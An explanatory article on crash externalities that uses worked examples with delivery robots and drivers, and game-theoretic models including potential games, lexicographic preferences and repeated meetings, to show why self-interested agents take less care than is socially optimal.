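# Crash externalities: why self-interested agents take too little care to avoid collisions

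## What is a crash externality?

A crash externality is the part of a collision's cost that an agent imposes on others and ignores when deciding how carefully to move. ("Crash" here means a physical collision, not a market crash.) For example, two delivery robots from different companies meet head-on in a narrow office corridor. Each can slow down, which makes its delivery late, or keep going at full speed. A collision damages both. Each robot's software has accurate figures for all of this and picks the speed that costs its own company least. As a result, both robots can end up keeping to full speed and colliding more often than the two companies would accept if they chose both speeds together.

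Suppose a collision costs each company 100. If both robots travel at full speed, the chance of a collision is 12%. If one slows down, the chance falls to 6%, and if both do, it falls to 2%. Slowing down costs a company 7 in lost time. A robot could also stop at the mouth of the corridor until the other has come through, which rules out a collision but costs its company 20.

| What the robots do | Chance of a collision | Cost of care | Expected crash losses, both companies | Total |
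|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at full speed | 12% | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| One slows down | 6% | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Both slow down | 2% | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| One waits, the other goes at full speed | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If one robot is at full speed, the other can halve the chance of a collision, from 12% to 6%, by slowing down. A collision would cost its company 100, so slowing down reduces the company's expected damage by 6. The delay costs 7, so the robot keeps its speed. If the first robot had already slowed, slowing as well would save the company only 4 and still cost 7. Full speed is therefore cheaper than slowing down whatever the other robot does, and waiting costs more than either. Each company ends up with an expected cost of 12. If both robots had slowed down, each company would have lost 7 to the delay and 2 in expected damage, or 9 in total.

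### The terms

An *agent* is anyone or anything that chooses its actions to serve its own goal, such as a driver, a satellite operator or a robot whose software picks its moves. *Care* is the use of time, money or effort to lower the chance of a crash, such as by slowing down, taking a detour or fitting better sensors. Wearing a seat belt does not count as care here, because it protects the wearer without changing the chance of a crash.

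The *expected loss* is the chance of a crash multiplied by the harm it would do, so a 12% chance of losing 100 counts as 12. Economists call this risk neutrality, because it treats that chance as no worse than a certain loss of 12. Real drivers and companies are often more cautious, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple and the externality does not depend on it.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that an agent's choice brings to others and that the agent does not count. When one robot slows down while the other is at full speed, it saves the other company 6, but it does not count that saving when it chooses its speed.

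A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Two robots at full speed are in one. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea in 1950 and 1951, and roboticists now use it for robots that navigate among other moving agents, as in *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024). A Nash equilibrium is stable, but not necessarily good for the group. Work on robots that plan paths around one another, such as *Game theoretic controller synthesis for multi-robot motion planning Part I* (2014), recognizes that the equilibrium and the best joint outcome may differ.

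An outcome is better for the group when it has a lower *social cost*, which is the sum of all agents' costs, including care, delay and crash losses. The *social optimum* is the set of choices with the lowest social cost. In the corridor, the optimum is for both robots to slow down, which gives a social cost of 18, compared with 24 in the equilibrium. Social cost doesn't measure how the costs are divided or whether the division is fair. If only one robot slows, the total is 19, nearly as low as the optimum, but the company that slowed bears 13 of it (7 for the delay and 6 in expected damage) and the company that kept its speed bears 6.

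### What "too little safety" means

Agents have too little safety when they take less care than would minimise their combined costs. The care that minimises those costs is the social optimum, and it can still leave some risk of a crash. In the corridor, the chance of a collision is 12% at the equilibrium and 2% at the optimum, so the excess risk is 10 percentage points. Removing the remaining 2 points would require one robot to wait, which would raise the total cost from 18 to 20.

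The economics of accident law uses the same standard. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, Shavell (2005) writes *x* for spending on care, *p(x)* for the probability of an accident and *h* for the harm it does. The goal is to minimize *x* + *p(x)h*. Each further unit of care lowers the probability by less than the one before, so care should stop when the next unit would cost more than the expected harm it prevents, which usually leaves some risk. Shavell's basic model includes harm only to the victim, but a collision in the corridor harms both companies, so *h* has to include the damage to both. Each robot's software includes only half of it.

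*Does Risk to Oneself Increase the Care Owed to Others?* (Cooter and Porat, 2000) gives a road example similar to the corridor. A driver with a broken seat-belt buckle is in a hurry. If he slowed from 30 to 25 miles per hour, he would lose time worth 100 to him, but the expected harm would fall by 75 for him and by another 75 for others. If nobody can hold him liable, he compares 100 with 75 and drives at 30, although slowing down would reduce total expected harm by 150. Cooter and Porat call this kind of risk a "joint risk" because the activity unavoidably creates it for both the actor and other people.

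The externality changes behaviour only when a precaution costs more than the harm it spares the agent but less than the harm it spares everyone. A self-interested agent then skips the precaution even though it is worth taking. In the example, for a robot that meets another at full speed, slowing down spares its own company a harm of 6 and the two companies together a harm of 12. The delay costs 7, so the robot doesn't slow down. If the delay cost only 3, both robots would slow down for their own companies' sake, and the externality would make no difference. If it cost 13, slowing down wouldn't be worthwhile even for the two companies together.

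The optimum can still include substantial expected harm. If Cooter and Porat's driver has a working seat belt, which they assume costs nothing to fasten and removes his own extra risk from speed, driving at 30 costs 75 in total, all of it in risk to others. Driving at 25 costs 100 in lost time, so 30 is now the right speed by this standard. One person's hurry can therefore outweigh another person's danger, which is a fair objection to using a standard that adds up costs across people. The crash externality is a failure by that same standard, since the agents in the corridor all end up worse off.

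### How carefully, and how much

Care is about how an agent moves, while *activity level* is about how much it moves, such as how many deliveries a company sends through the corridor or how many miles someone drives. Vickrey (1968) drew this distinction in *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance*, separating choices such as whether to take the bus or the car, and which route to drive, from the manner of driving, which may be careful, absent-minded or reckless. He thought the difference mattered in practice because outsiders can observe the first kind of choice and set a charge for it in advance, but can hardly see the second.

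Even when every agent takes the socially optimal level of care, there can still be too much activity. Suppose the building's manager makes every robot slow down in the corridor, so that both robots take optimal care. A delivery run that meets another robot now costs its own company 7 in lost time and 2 in expected damage, and costs the other company 2 in expected damage. If the run is worth 10 to the company that sends it, the company will send it, because its own costs are only 9. But the run costs the two companies 11 in total, which is more than it is worth, so it should not be made.

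The standard treatment is Shavell (1980), *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Drivers in his example take all the care the law demands, so they don't have to pay for the accidents that still happen, and pedestrians bear the loss. A driver deciding whether to make one more trip therefore weighs only the pleasure or use of it, and will go out on a whim even though each trip adds to the expected harm to pedestrians. A company whose own robot gets damaged in a crash counts some of the harm from an extra mile, which reduces the excess travel but does not eliminate it.

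A policy can also correct one margin without correcting the other. A rule that makes robots move very slowly may leave the number of runs too high, and a fee on each run may reduce traffic but leave the remaining robots moving too fast. It therefore helps to check whether a figure for a crash externality measures the harm from moving less carefully or the harm from moving more.

### What it is not

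Careful agents produce crash externalities too, though people tend to blame crashes on reckless drivers. A reckless agent disregards danger, even to itself. The robots in the corridor were not reckless, because their software would accept any delay that cost less than the damage it spared their own company. *The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2005) gives the example of two cars that collide at a junction after one runs a red light and the other crosses on green. Only the first driver was negligent, but the crash would not have happened if either had taken the subway, so in the economic sense each caused all of it. Vickrey had similarly argued that giving people a reason to drive defensively, and not merely without negligence, is as important as giving them a reason not to be reckless. Reckless drivers often impose very large costs on others, but if they all left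 the road, the remaining drivers would still count only their own share of the harm.

Ignorance of the risk is a separate problem. Each robot in the corridor knows the true probabilities, so better information would not slow it down, but an error might. Suppose one robot's software estimated the effect of slowing down at eight percentage points when the truth is six. It would accept the delay, since 8 is more than 7. Its own company would be worse off by 1, but the two companies together would be better off by 5. Real agents misjudge risk in both directions, so ignorance may add to the externality or partly hide it, and the two cannot be distinguished from a count of crashes alone. They do need different remedies, because a warning sign helps an agent that has underestimated the danger to itself, but not one that has estimated that danger correctly and has no reason to consider the danger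 to others.

The robots in the corridor give the other company's loss no weight, and this indifference is enough to produce the result. A malicious agent would be worse, because it counts another's loss as a gain and might pay to bring it about. An agent that *internalises* a cost bears it or counts it in full. If each robot's software gave the other company's damage the same weight as its own, slowing down would be worth 12 to it when the other robot was at full speed, and 8 when the other had already slowed. Both figures exceed the 7 that the delay costs, so both robots would slow down, even though their sensors, their information and the damage from a collision would be unchanged.

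### Where the idea comes from

The general idea comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He observed that investors look to their private return, which can differ from the return to society when some of the effects fall on people who can neither be charged for a benefit nor claim compensation for a harm. His examples include factory smoke, which dirties a whole town's washing, and motor cars, which wear out the roads. Vickrey applied this idea to car accidents in 1968, and Edlin and Karaca-Mandic credit him as the first to see clearly that the amount of driving, as well as its quality, has an accident externality. Li and Vorobeychik (2019) applied it to autonomous vehicles in *Path Planning Games*. Economists and computer scientists had long studied how selfish route choices slow traffic, but their models left out each traveller's tradeoff between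 speed and safety. Li and Vorobeychik focused on that tradeoff and found, in simulations, that agents who all care about safety can still settle on more collisions than any of them would want.

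## Why does each agent take less care than would be best for all?

When a collision harms both parties, each bears the full burden of its own care but gets only part of the benefit. The robots in the corridor could only go at full speed, slow down or wait. Most agents can adjust their care more finely, for instance by changing their speed or the distance they keep. A model in which care varies continuously shows how far their care falls short of the optimum.

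### A model with two agents

Agent 1 takes care *x*₁ and agent 2 takes care *x*₂. Care costs agent *i* an amount *c*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), and each further unit costs more than the one before. A crash happens with probability *p*(*x*₁, *x*₂), which falls when either agent takes more care, and it costs agent *i* a loss of *L*ᵢ. Each agent chooses its own care to minimise its own cost:

*c*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + *p*(*x*₁, *x*₂)*L*ᵢ

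Social cost adds up the costs of both agents:

*c*₁(*x*₁) + *c*₂(*x*₂) + *p*(*x*₁, *x*₂)(*L*₁ + *L*₂)

Dharmapala and Hoffmann (2002), in *Bilateral Accidents with Intrinsically Interdependent Costs of Precaution*, use a more general version of this sum. They credit Leong and Arlen with extending the standard model of accident law, in which only the victim suffers harm, to accidents that harm both sides. Arlen (1990), in *Reconsidering Efficient Tort Rules for Personal Injury*, holds that most accidents for which the law allows a claim come from risks that each side poses to the other, so the extension applies widely.

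An agent that counts only its own loss stops adding care when the next unit would cost as much as it saves that agent:

*c*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = −(∂*p*/∂*x*ᵢ) × *L*ᵢ

The left side is the marginal cost of care, meaning the cost of one more small unit. The right side is the fall in the chance of a crash that this unit brings, multiplied by the agent's own loss. (The minus sign turns the fall into a positive number.) At the social optimum the condition is

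*c*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = −(∂*p*/∂*x*ᵢ) × (*L*₁ + *L*₂)

A self-interested agent's choice of care differs from the one that would be best for all only because it ignores the other agent's loss. The agent stops adding care when the burden of one more unit would almost exactly equal its own saving from that unit. The other agent's entire saving would be an additional benefit.

If a crash harms two agents equally, each counts half the harm. If it harms *n* agents equally, each counts 1/*n* of it. Here *n* is the number of agents harmed in a single crash, which may be far smaller than the number on the road. If a thousand drivers only ever collide in pairs, with equal losses, each still counts half the harm of a crash. That share drops below half if the crash also hurts bystanders.

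Pedersen (2001), in *A Game Theoretical Approach to Road Safety*, derived conditions of this kind for drivers and pedestrians. He also let care reduce the severity of a crash, as a lower speed usually does. One road user's care then makes a crash less likely and reduces the other's loss if one happens, but the first counts neither of these benefits to the other. The losses in the model are what road users still bear after any insurance has paid out. Pedersen assumes that insurance never covers everything, because some harm isn't monetary.

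In Li and Vorobeychik's simulations, each path planner minimises a weighted sum of its travel time and a measure of its own collision risk. The sum likewise omits the harm to the other agent in a collision, which Li and Vorobeychik give as the main reason for the excess collisions.

### A worked example

Suppose that the chance of a crash is 10% if neither agent takes any care, and that each unit of care by either agent takes one unit off it:

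*p* = 0.10 − *x*₁ − *x*₂

Care of 0.01 therefore lowers the chance of a crash by one percentage point. Care costs 2,500*x*ᵢ², and a crash costs each agent 100. These figures are illustrative. The table shows what happens as one agent raises its care in steps.

| Increase in one agent's care | Extra cost of care | Fall in its own expected loss | Fall in both agents' expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
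| 0 to 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 1.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | 1.75 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 2.25 | 1 | 2 |

A self-interested agent stops at 0.02 because the next step costs 1.25 and saves it only 1. The best level for the two agents together is 0.04. Calculus gives the same answers. The marginal cost of care is 5,000*x*ᵢ. Setting it equal to 100 gives the self-interested agent's choice of 0.02, and setting it equal to 200 gives the optimum of 0.04.

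In the equilibrium, both agents take care of 0.02 and the chance of a crash is 6%. Each pays 1 for care and expects to lose 6, a total of 7. At the optimum, both take care of 0.04 and the chance of a crash is 2%. Each pays 4 for care and expects to lose 2, a total of 6, so both would prefer the optimum.

They don't stay there, because either can lower its own total cost by taking less care. If one agent goes from 0.04 back to 0.02 while the other stays at 0.04, it saves 3 on care but raises the chance of a crash from 2% to 4%. That raises each agent's expected loss by 2. The first agent's total cost therefore falls from 6 to 5, while the other's rises from 6 to 8. In the table below, agent 1's cost comes first in each cell.

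| | Agent 2 takes care of 0.02 | Agent 2 takes care of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes care of 0.02** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Agent 1 takes care of 0.04** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get shorter sentences if both kept silent than if both confessed. Here, agent 1 loses less by taking little care, whether agent 2 takes little care (7 against 8) or much (5 against 6), and the same holds for agent 2. The choice between full speed and slowing down in the corridor was also a prisoner's dilemma.

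The result doesn't depend on restricting the agents to two levels of care, which only makes the table easier to read. In this example, 0.02 costs an agent the least of all possible levels, whatever the other agent does, because a given amount of care by one agent lowers the chance of a crash by the same amount however careful the other is.

Self-interest still leads agents to take some care, because they can get hurt themselves. If they took no care, the chance of a crash would be 10% and they would lose 20 between them. They lose 14 in the equilibrium and 12 at the optimum, so self-interested care achieves three-quarters of the possible saving in this example.

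### When one agent's care changes the other's choice

The value of an agent's care often depends on what the other agent is doing. A 1987 model by Boyer and Dionne assumed identical drivers and left this dependence out. Pedersen built on their model and allowed the dependence to go in either direction. Two agents' levels of care are *substitutes* if more care by one makes further care by the other less worthwhile. In the corridor, for example, slowing down cuts the chance of a collision by six percentage points when the other robot is at full speed, but by only four when the other has already slowed. Levels of care are *complements* if more care by one makes the other's care more worthwhile. Pedersen gives the example of two drivers who are both going fast. If only one slows a little, it may not help much while the other is still speeding.

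This dependence matters most when one agent moves first and the other can see what it has done. If the agents' levels of care are substitutes, the first mover gains by being less careful than if both chose at once, because the other then has to make up for it. Pedersen suggests that a driver meeting a pedestrian may do this by showing a fairly high speed early, which forces the pedestrian to be careful. He expects the driver to wait instead when the pedestrian is a child, who may not act rationally. Two drivers who both want to go first can end up each holding to an unsafe speed and waiting for the other to give way.

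With complements, the first mover instead takes extra care, because this induces the other to take more as well. Both end up better off than if they had chosen simultaneously. The second mover gains more, since it adds less care than the first, so each would rather move second. Pedersen finds that care still falls short of the optimum when agents choose in sequence. In the worked example above, the order makes no difference because each agent's best level of care is 0.02 whatever the other does.

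An agent's care can also change how hard it is for the other agent to take care, which the two-agent model leaves out. Dharmapala and Hoffmann describe a driver who weaves between lanes without signalling. The driver behind can still keep a safe distance, but only by giving the road attention they would otherwise have spent planning the next day's work. They also mention tall sport utility vehicles, which give their own drivers a better view but block the view of drivers behind. An agent that ignores these effects overlooks a second benefit of its care, so its care falls even further below the optimum. Care can also burden others, as when a slow driver delays everyone behind. Ignoring that delay leads an agent to take more care, which offsets part of the shortfall.

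### The general argument for equal losses

Pedersen gives a proof that does not depend on particular numbers. Suppose that neither agent takes more care at the optimum than in the equilibrium. Then each agent is at least as well off in the equilibrium, because its own care there is its best reply to the other's, and the other is at least as careful there as at the optimum. But the optimum must be better for at least one of them, so the supposition is false. Pedersen concludes that both agents take too little care, but the argument shows only that at least one of them does.

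In equilibrium, one agent can take more care than is optimal even though the risk of a collision is too high. Suppose that in the corridor example, slowing down costs a company only 3 and waiting costs 9.5. Both robots then choose to slow down. Each company pays 3 for the delay and 2 in expected damage, so the total is 10. If one robot waited and the other came through at full speed, the total would be only 9.5. The optimum therefore requires more care from one robot and less from the other. But waiting would raise a robot's own company's cost from 5 to 9.5, so neither robot waits. The chance of a collision is 2% in equilibrium, compared with zero at the optimum.

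The chance of a crash is therefore a better thing to study than each agent's care. If a crash is equally bad for every agent, a simple argument covers any number of agents and almost any kind of choice. It uses the theory of *potential games*, in which one function, the potential, tracks every agent's gain from changing its own choice.

Suppose a crash harms *n* agents and costs each of them *L*. Let *K* stand for the sum of all their private costs other than crash losses, such as delay, fuel and effort, and suppose that each agent's part of *K* depends only on its own choice. The potential is then

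*K* + *pL*

If one agent changes its choice, its own cost changes by the change in its private cost plus *L* times the change in *p*. The potential changes by exactly the same amount, because nobody else's private cost has moved. Social cost, by contrast, is

*K* + *npL*

The two expressions differ only in how often they count the crash loss. Sandholm (2009) explains in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* why the potential counts it once. He splits a game into component games where only certain players' choices affect the payoffs. The game has a potential exactly when all the active players in each component have identical payoffs, and the potential is the sum of those shared payoffs. Each agent bears only its own delay, but the crash loss is the same for every agent, so the sum includes it once, however many agents bear it.

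In the worked example the potential and social cost rank the outcomes in opposite orders:

| Care taken by the two agents | Cost of care (*K*) | Chance of a crash | Potential (loss counted once) | Social cost (loss counted twice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 2 | 6% | 8 | 14 |
| 0.02 and 0.04 | 5 | 4% | 9 | 13 |
| 0.04 and 0.04 | 8 | 2% | 10 | 12 |

A set of choices that minimises the potential must be a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could lower its own cost by changing its choice would lower the potential too. Call this equilibrium *e* and the social optimum *o*. Since *e* has the lowest potential of any outcome, its potential is no higher than that of *o*:

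*K*(*e*) + *L p*(*e*) ≤ *K*(*o*) + *L p*(*o*)

Since *o* has the lowest social cost of any outcome, its social cost is no higher than that of *e*:

*K*(*o*) + *nL p*(*o*) ≤ *K*(*e*) + *nL p*(*e*)

Add the two inequalities. *K*(*e*) and *K*(*o*) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

(*n* − 1)*L p*(*o*) ≤ (*n* − 1)*L p*(*e*)

With at least two agents and a positive loss, this means that *p*(*o*) ≤ *p*(*e*), so the equilibrium that minimises the potential is never safer than the optimum. The first inequality then implies that *K*(*e*) ≤ *K*(*o*), so the agents in this equilibrium never spend more on care and delay combined than they would at the optimum.

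A single controller that ran all the agents, but valued each crash as though only one of them suffered the loss, would choose *e*. If it then learned the full loss, it would have no reason to accept more crashes than before, and might take more care to have fewer.

The argument does not require smooth cost functions or diminishing returns to care. Agents can differ in how burdensome they find care, and their choices can be routes, departure times or speeds. The inequality also allows the two outcomes to be equally safe, as they are when a precaution is so easy that everyone takes it anyway or so burdensome that nobody should.

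The argument also applies to traffic in which cars crash in pairs. Suppose that both cars in a crash bear the same loss and that the chance of a crash between two cars depends only on what those two do. The potential then includes each pair's loss once, while social cost includes it twice. If every crash causes the same loss, the same two inequalities show that the expected number of crashes in *e* is at least as high as at the optimum.

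In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) study driving with a similar cost structure. They divide each driver's cost into a personal part, such as discomfort from hard acceleration, and a joint part that rises as cars get closer together. They note that driving games of this kind are often potential games, in which any change that lowers an agent's own cost also lowers a quantity called the potential. If the number of possible choices is finite, the potential cannot fall forever, so self-interested agents who keep making such changes eventually reach an equilibrium without anyone working out the whole game in advance.

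But a potential game can have several equilibria, and the argument covers only the one with the lowest potential, which the agents may not reach. It also doesn't cover crashes that cost one party much more than the other, as when a lorry hits a cyclist, because the private costs no longer cancel. In those cases, the argument's conclusion can be false.

### Why better information does not help

Like the robots in the corridor, the agents in the model already know everything relevant. Dharmapala and Hoffmann similarly assume that both parties know their payoffs and the legal rules, agree on the probability of an accident and make no errors in choosing their actions.

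In the worked example, an agent that cuts its care from 0.04 to 0.02 raises the other agent's loss by 2. Telling the agent this doesn't change its choice, because the cost it minimises doesn't include the other agent's loss. Assuring it that the other agent will be careful doesn't help either, because 0.02 still minimises its cost. If their care were substitutes, the assurance would lead it to take even less care, because an agent has less reason to be careful when it expects the other to be.

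Accurate information helps agents that underestimate the danger to themselves, but they still take too little care. Suppose both agents wrongly believe that a crash would cost them 50. Each chooses a care level of only 0.01, the chance of a crash is 8%, and each in fact bears a cost of 8.25. When they learn that the true loss is 100, they raise their care to 0.02 and the cost to each falls to 7. It would fall to 6 if each agent also took the other's loss into account.

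Correcting an overestimate of the danger can do harm, because the overestimate can make up for the externality, as it did in the corridor. If both agents believed that a crash would cost them 200, each would choose a care level of 0.04, which is the optimum, and bear a true cost of 6. If they then learned the truth, both would take less care, and each agent's cost would rise to 7.

People are more complicated than the agents in the model. A road safety campaign that shows drivers what happened to someone they might have hit may make them more careful by making them care about another person's loss, which changes their goal as well as their beliefs. Information about how others have behaved can also matter when the same agents meet repeatedly, since an agent that takes less care now may lose the other's cooperation later. Most encounters in traffic are between strangers, who have no future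 cooperation to lose. In a single encounter, a promise to take care of 0.04 is unreliable because each agent saves 1 by breaking it.

Pedersen doubts that road users make these calculations each time they meet. They rarely know what kind of person is coming towards them, so he thinks they more likely settle on a norm that serves them tolerably well in every encounter. The model might then explain the norms better than any single encounter. He offers no data on this, but suggests recording road users' speed and concentration when they meet to infer their preferences.

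## Is an equilibrium always less safe than the social optimum?

No, self-interested agents can also reach an equilibrium that is safer than the social optimum, or exactly as safe. Some exceptions come from the limits already noted in the argument from potential games. Others arise because agents refuse to accept any danger to save time, or because they meet more than once.

### Settling on the wrong convention

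Suppose two robots meet head-on in a wider corridor, where each can keep to its right or to its left. Keeping right costs nothing, but keeping left costs 1.5 because the robot must cross over slowly at each end. If both keep right, they pass at full speed and each has an expected crash loss of 1. If both keep left, they pass so slowly that there is no risk. If one keeps right and the other left, they end up on the same side, and each has an expected loss of 2. The table shows each robot's total expected cost, with robot 1's first.

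| | Robot 2 keeps right | Robot 2 keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 keeps right** | 1, 1 | 2, 3.5 |
| **Robot 1 keeps left** | 3.5, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Both robots keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping left. The optimum is for both to keep right, at a social cost of 2. If both keep left, the social cost is 3 but they never crash, so this equilibrium is safer than the optimum. Neither robot gains by switching to the right alone, because its own cost would rise from 1.5 to 2.

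The potential is 1 when both keep right and 3 when both keep left, so the general argument still holds for the first equilibrium but not for robots that have reached the second. They are unlikely to get there by accident, since a robot would keep left only if it thought the chance of the other doing so was above five in six. But a habit or a rule could start the convention, which would then sustain itself. Planning software can also get stuck at a worse equilibrium. Zanardi and colleagues point out that most methods for computing equilibria in driving are guaranteed only to find one near their starting point.

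Having several equilibria can also help. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes systems that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts from "weakest link" systems, which depend on the smallest effort. He had programmers and system administrators in mind, but some precautions against crashes also depend on the weakest link. If two vehicles avoid each other by exchanging their positions over the radio, a good radio in one is of little use when the other has a bad one.

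If only the less careful agent's care level counts in the worked example, with twice the effect, the chance of a crash is still 6% when both agents choose 0.02 and 2% when both choose 0.04. But an agent that drops from 0.04 to 0.02 on its own now raises the chance from 2% to 6%, rather than to 4%. It would save 3 on care and lose 4 in expected damage, so it stays at 0.04, which is the optimum. Varian proves that for any number of identical agents, the best weakest-link equilibrium is exactly as reliable as the optimum.

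However, every shared level of care below 0.04 is also an equilibrium, including none at all, because extra care by one agent alone achieves nothing. (Airlines deciding whether to screen baggage can get stuck in much the same way.) Varian thinks the best equilibrium is the likely outcome, since both agents prefer it to the others. He also shows that they will reach it if one agent moves first and the other can see how much care it took.

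### Too much care from the wrong agent

When risk depends on the agents' total care, one of them can take too much while the two together take too little. Let the chance of a crash be

*p* = 0.1 × e^(−*X*)

where *X* is the sum of the two agents' care. A unit of care costs agent 1 only 1 but costs agent 2 twice as much. A crash costs agent 1 a loss of 40 and agent 2 a loss of 100. These figures are again illustrative.

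With this formula, a small increase in care lowers the chance of a crash, *p*, by *p* times the increase. Agent 1 therefore stops adding care when 40*p* = 1, or *p* = 2.5%. Agent 2 stops when 100*p* = 2, or *p* = 2%. Because agent 2 keeps adding care after agent 1 would stop, agent 1 can leave all the care to it. At the optimum, agent 1 supplies all the care because its care costs less, and it continues until 140*p* = 1, or *p* = 0.71%.

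| | Care by agent 1 | Care by agent 2 | Chance of a crash | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 1.61 | 2% | 0.80 | 5.22 | 6.02 |
| Social optimum | 2.64 | 0 | 0.71% | 2.92 | 0.71 | 3.64 |
| Agent 2 moves first | 1.39 | 0 | 2.5% | 2.39 | 2.50 | 4.89 |

This example drops the assumption that the agents are alike. Agent 2's level of care is 1.61 when the optimum is zero, so not every agent takes too little. The agents still crash too often, and Varian shows that total effort in this kind of game always falls short of the optimum. The agent that gains the most per unit of cost takes all the care, even if another agent could do so at lower cost. Unlike the companies in the corridor, agent 1 would be worse off at the optimum. Its cost would rise from 0.80 to 2.92, although agent 2 would save enough to compensate it.

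The last row of the table shows what happens if agent 2 can commit to taking no care before agent 1 chooses. Agent 1 then has to protect itself, and stops adding care at 2.5%. Varian finds that moving in sequence never makes this kind of system more reliable and can make it less so. Here the change leads to more crashes, but it is still an improvement because the agent whose care costs less now supplies it, and the social cost falls from 6.02 to 4.89.

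When losses are unequal, even the only equilibrium can be safer than the optimum. Suppose a lorry and a cyclist approach a narrow bridge, and a crash would cost the cyclist 100 and the lorry driver nothing. The chance of a crash is 12% if neither takes care. The lorry driver could slow down at a cost of 2, which would cut the chance to 2%, or the cyclist could stop and wait at a cost of 10, which would cut it to zero. The lorry driver has no selfish reason to slow down, so the cyclist waits, which removes the risk at a social cost of 10. At the optimum, the lorry driver slows down and the cyclist rides on, with a 2% chance of a crash and a social cost of 4.

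### When avoiding a crash comes first

So far every agent has accepted some risk when removing it would cost too much. Researchers who write software for vehicles often assume that no saving in time can justify a collision. Miller and Mitra's *Multi-agent motion planning using differential games with lexicographic preferences* gives each agent a collision cost and a personal cost, such as time or fuel. The agent compares outcomes by their collision cost and uses the personal cost only to break a tie. This ordering is called *lexicographic* because a dictionary sorts words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

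Suppose the robots in the original corridor put minimizing the chance of a collision first and minimizing delay second. If one robot is coming through at full speed, the other waits, because only waiting brings the chance to zero. If one waits, the other goes at full speed, since slowing down would gain nothing. There are thus two equilibria, each with one robot waiting and no risk. By the earlier standard this is more safety than is worthwhile, since the social cost is 20 rather than 18. By the robots' own ranking, though, zero risk is right, and they disagree only about which of them should wait.

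The externality disappears because the potential now ranks outcomes in the same order as social cost. Miller and Mitra's potential is a pair of numbers: half the sum of the agents' collision costs, followed by the sum of their personal costs. Halving the collision costs doesn't change which of two outcomes has the lower total, so if each agent's personal cost depends only on its own movements, the outcome with the lowest potential is also the social optimum. *Urban Driving Games with Lexicographic Preferences and Socially Efficient Nash Equilibria* (Zanardi, Mion and colleagues, 2021) introduced games of this kind. Miller and Mitra extended them to races, where an agent also gains from its rivals' costs.

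The other equilibria can still be wasteful. If waiting costs one company 20 and the other 5, the second should wait, but it is also an equilibrium for the first to wait. Robots that have not agreed on an equilibrium may also each expect the other to wait, in which case both go at full speed and the chance of a collision is 12%. In later work on selfish driving, Zanardi and colleagues argue that the hard part of driving among others is coordinating on who goes first.

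The law can settle the matter, though traffic rules usually cover only two vehicles at a time. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ship that must hold its course and speed for a vessel overtaking it but also turn to starboard for another crossing its path. International rules put avoiding a collision above both duties but don't rank the two duties against each other. In the model, each ship puts the legal ranking above its own aims and can add private aims wherever the law leaves a choice. Lercher and colleagues prove that adding these aims can remove equilibria but never create them. If several equilibria remain, the ships pick the one that scores best on a measure the law is assumed to supply, and a fixed public rule breaks ties.

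In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2024) allow more than two ranks. Each player has a sequence of priorities and pursues a lower one only as far as it does not compromise a higher one. These games quickly become hard to solve as players and ranks are added. In *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference*, de las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues (2025) therefore find approximate solutions by having simulated vehicles repeatedly update their best replies over short stretches of time.

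The absolute priority behind this exception works well when planned paths either collide or don't, because many paths then tie at zero collisions and the agents can choose the quickest. Such ties are rare in real movement. If every trip carries some small risk, an agent that always puts risk first would accept any delay to reduce it slightly, and might never set out. Designers can avoid this by treating any gap above a set distance as safe, but they then have to decide how much risk that distance should leave. In Zanardi and colleagues' later model, avoiding collisions still comes first, but drivers weigh a penalty for driving close together against their own comfort. Each driver counts only its own share of that penalty, so the externality returns in how much room they leave.

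### Meeting again

Agents that meet often can also take turns giving way. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) studies a system in which an agent that yields at an intersection earns credits, called karma, that make it easier to claim priority later. In the computed equilibria, self-interested agents come very close to what a central planner would achieve. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) tested a version on 400 people recruited online, in groups of 20.

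In each of 50 rounds, the participants met a random, anonymous partner and bid karma for a resource whose value to them varied from round to round. The higher bidder got the resource, and the computer shared out the payments among the group. About 90% of the participants did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the rest had dropped out of bidding. The experiment supports karma as a way to decide who goes first, but it does not test whether people would also drive more carefully, because the loser of a bid only went without the resource and nobody could crash.

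Repetition can support care as well. In the worked example from the last section, each agent bears a cost of 6 when both choose care of 0.04, and 7 when both choose 0.02. An agent that cuts its care alone bears only 5. Suppose both agents choose 0.04 until one of them cuts its care, and both choose 0.02 from then on. The agent that cuts its care first lowers its cost by 1 at that meeting and raises it by 1 at every later one. If the chance of meeting again is always *δ*, the expected number of later meetings is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so an agent gains nothing by cutting its care as long as *δ* is at least one half.

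For this cooperation to last, the two agents must have a good chance of meeting again, care about later losses, and not know which meeting will be the last. If they know, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the last meeting. Neither then has a reason to be careful in the meeting before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

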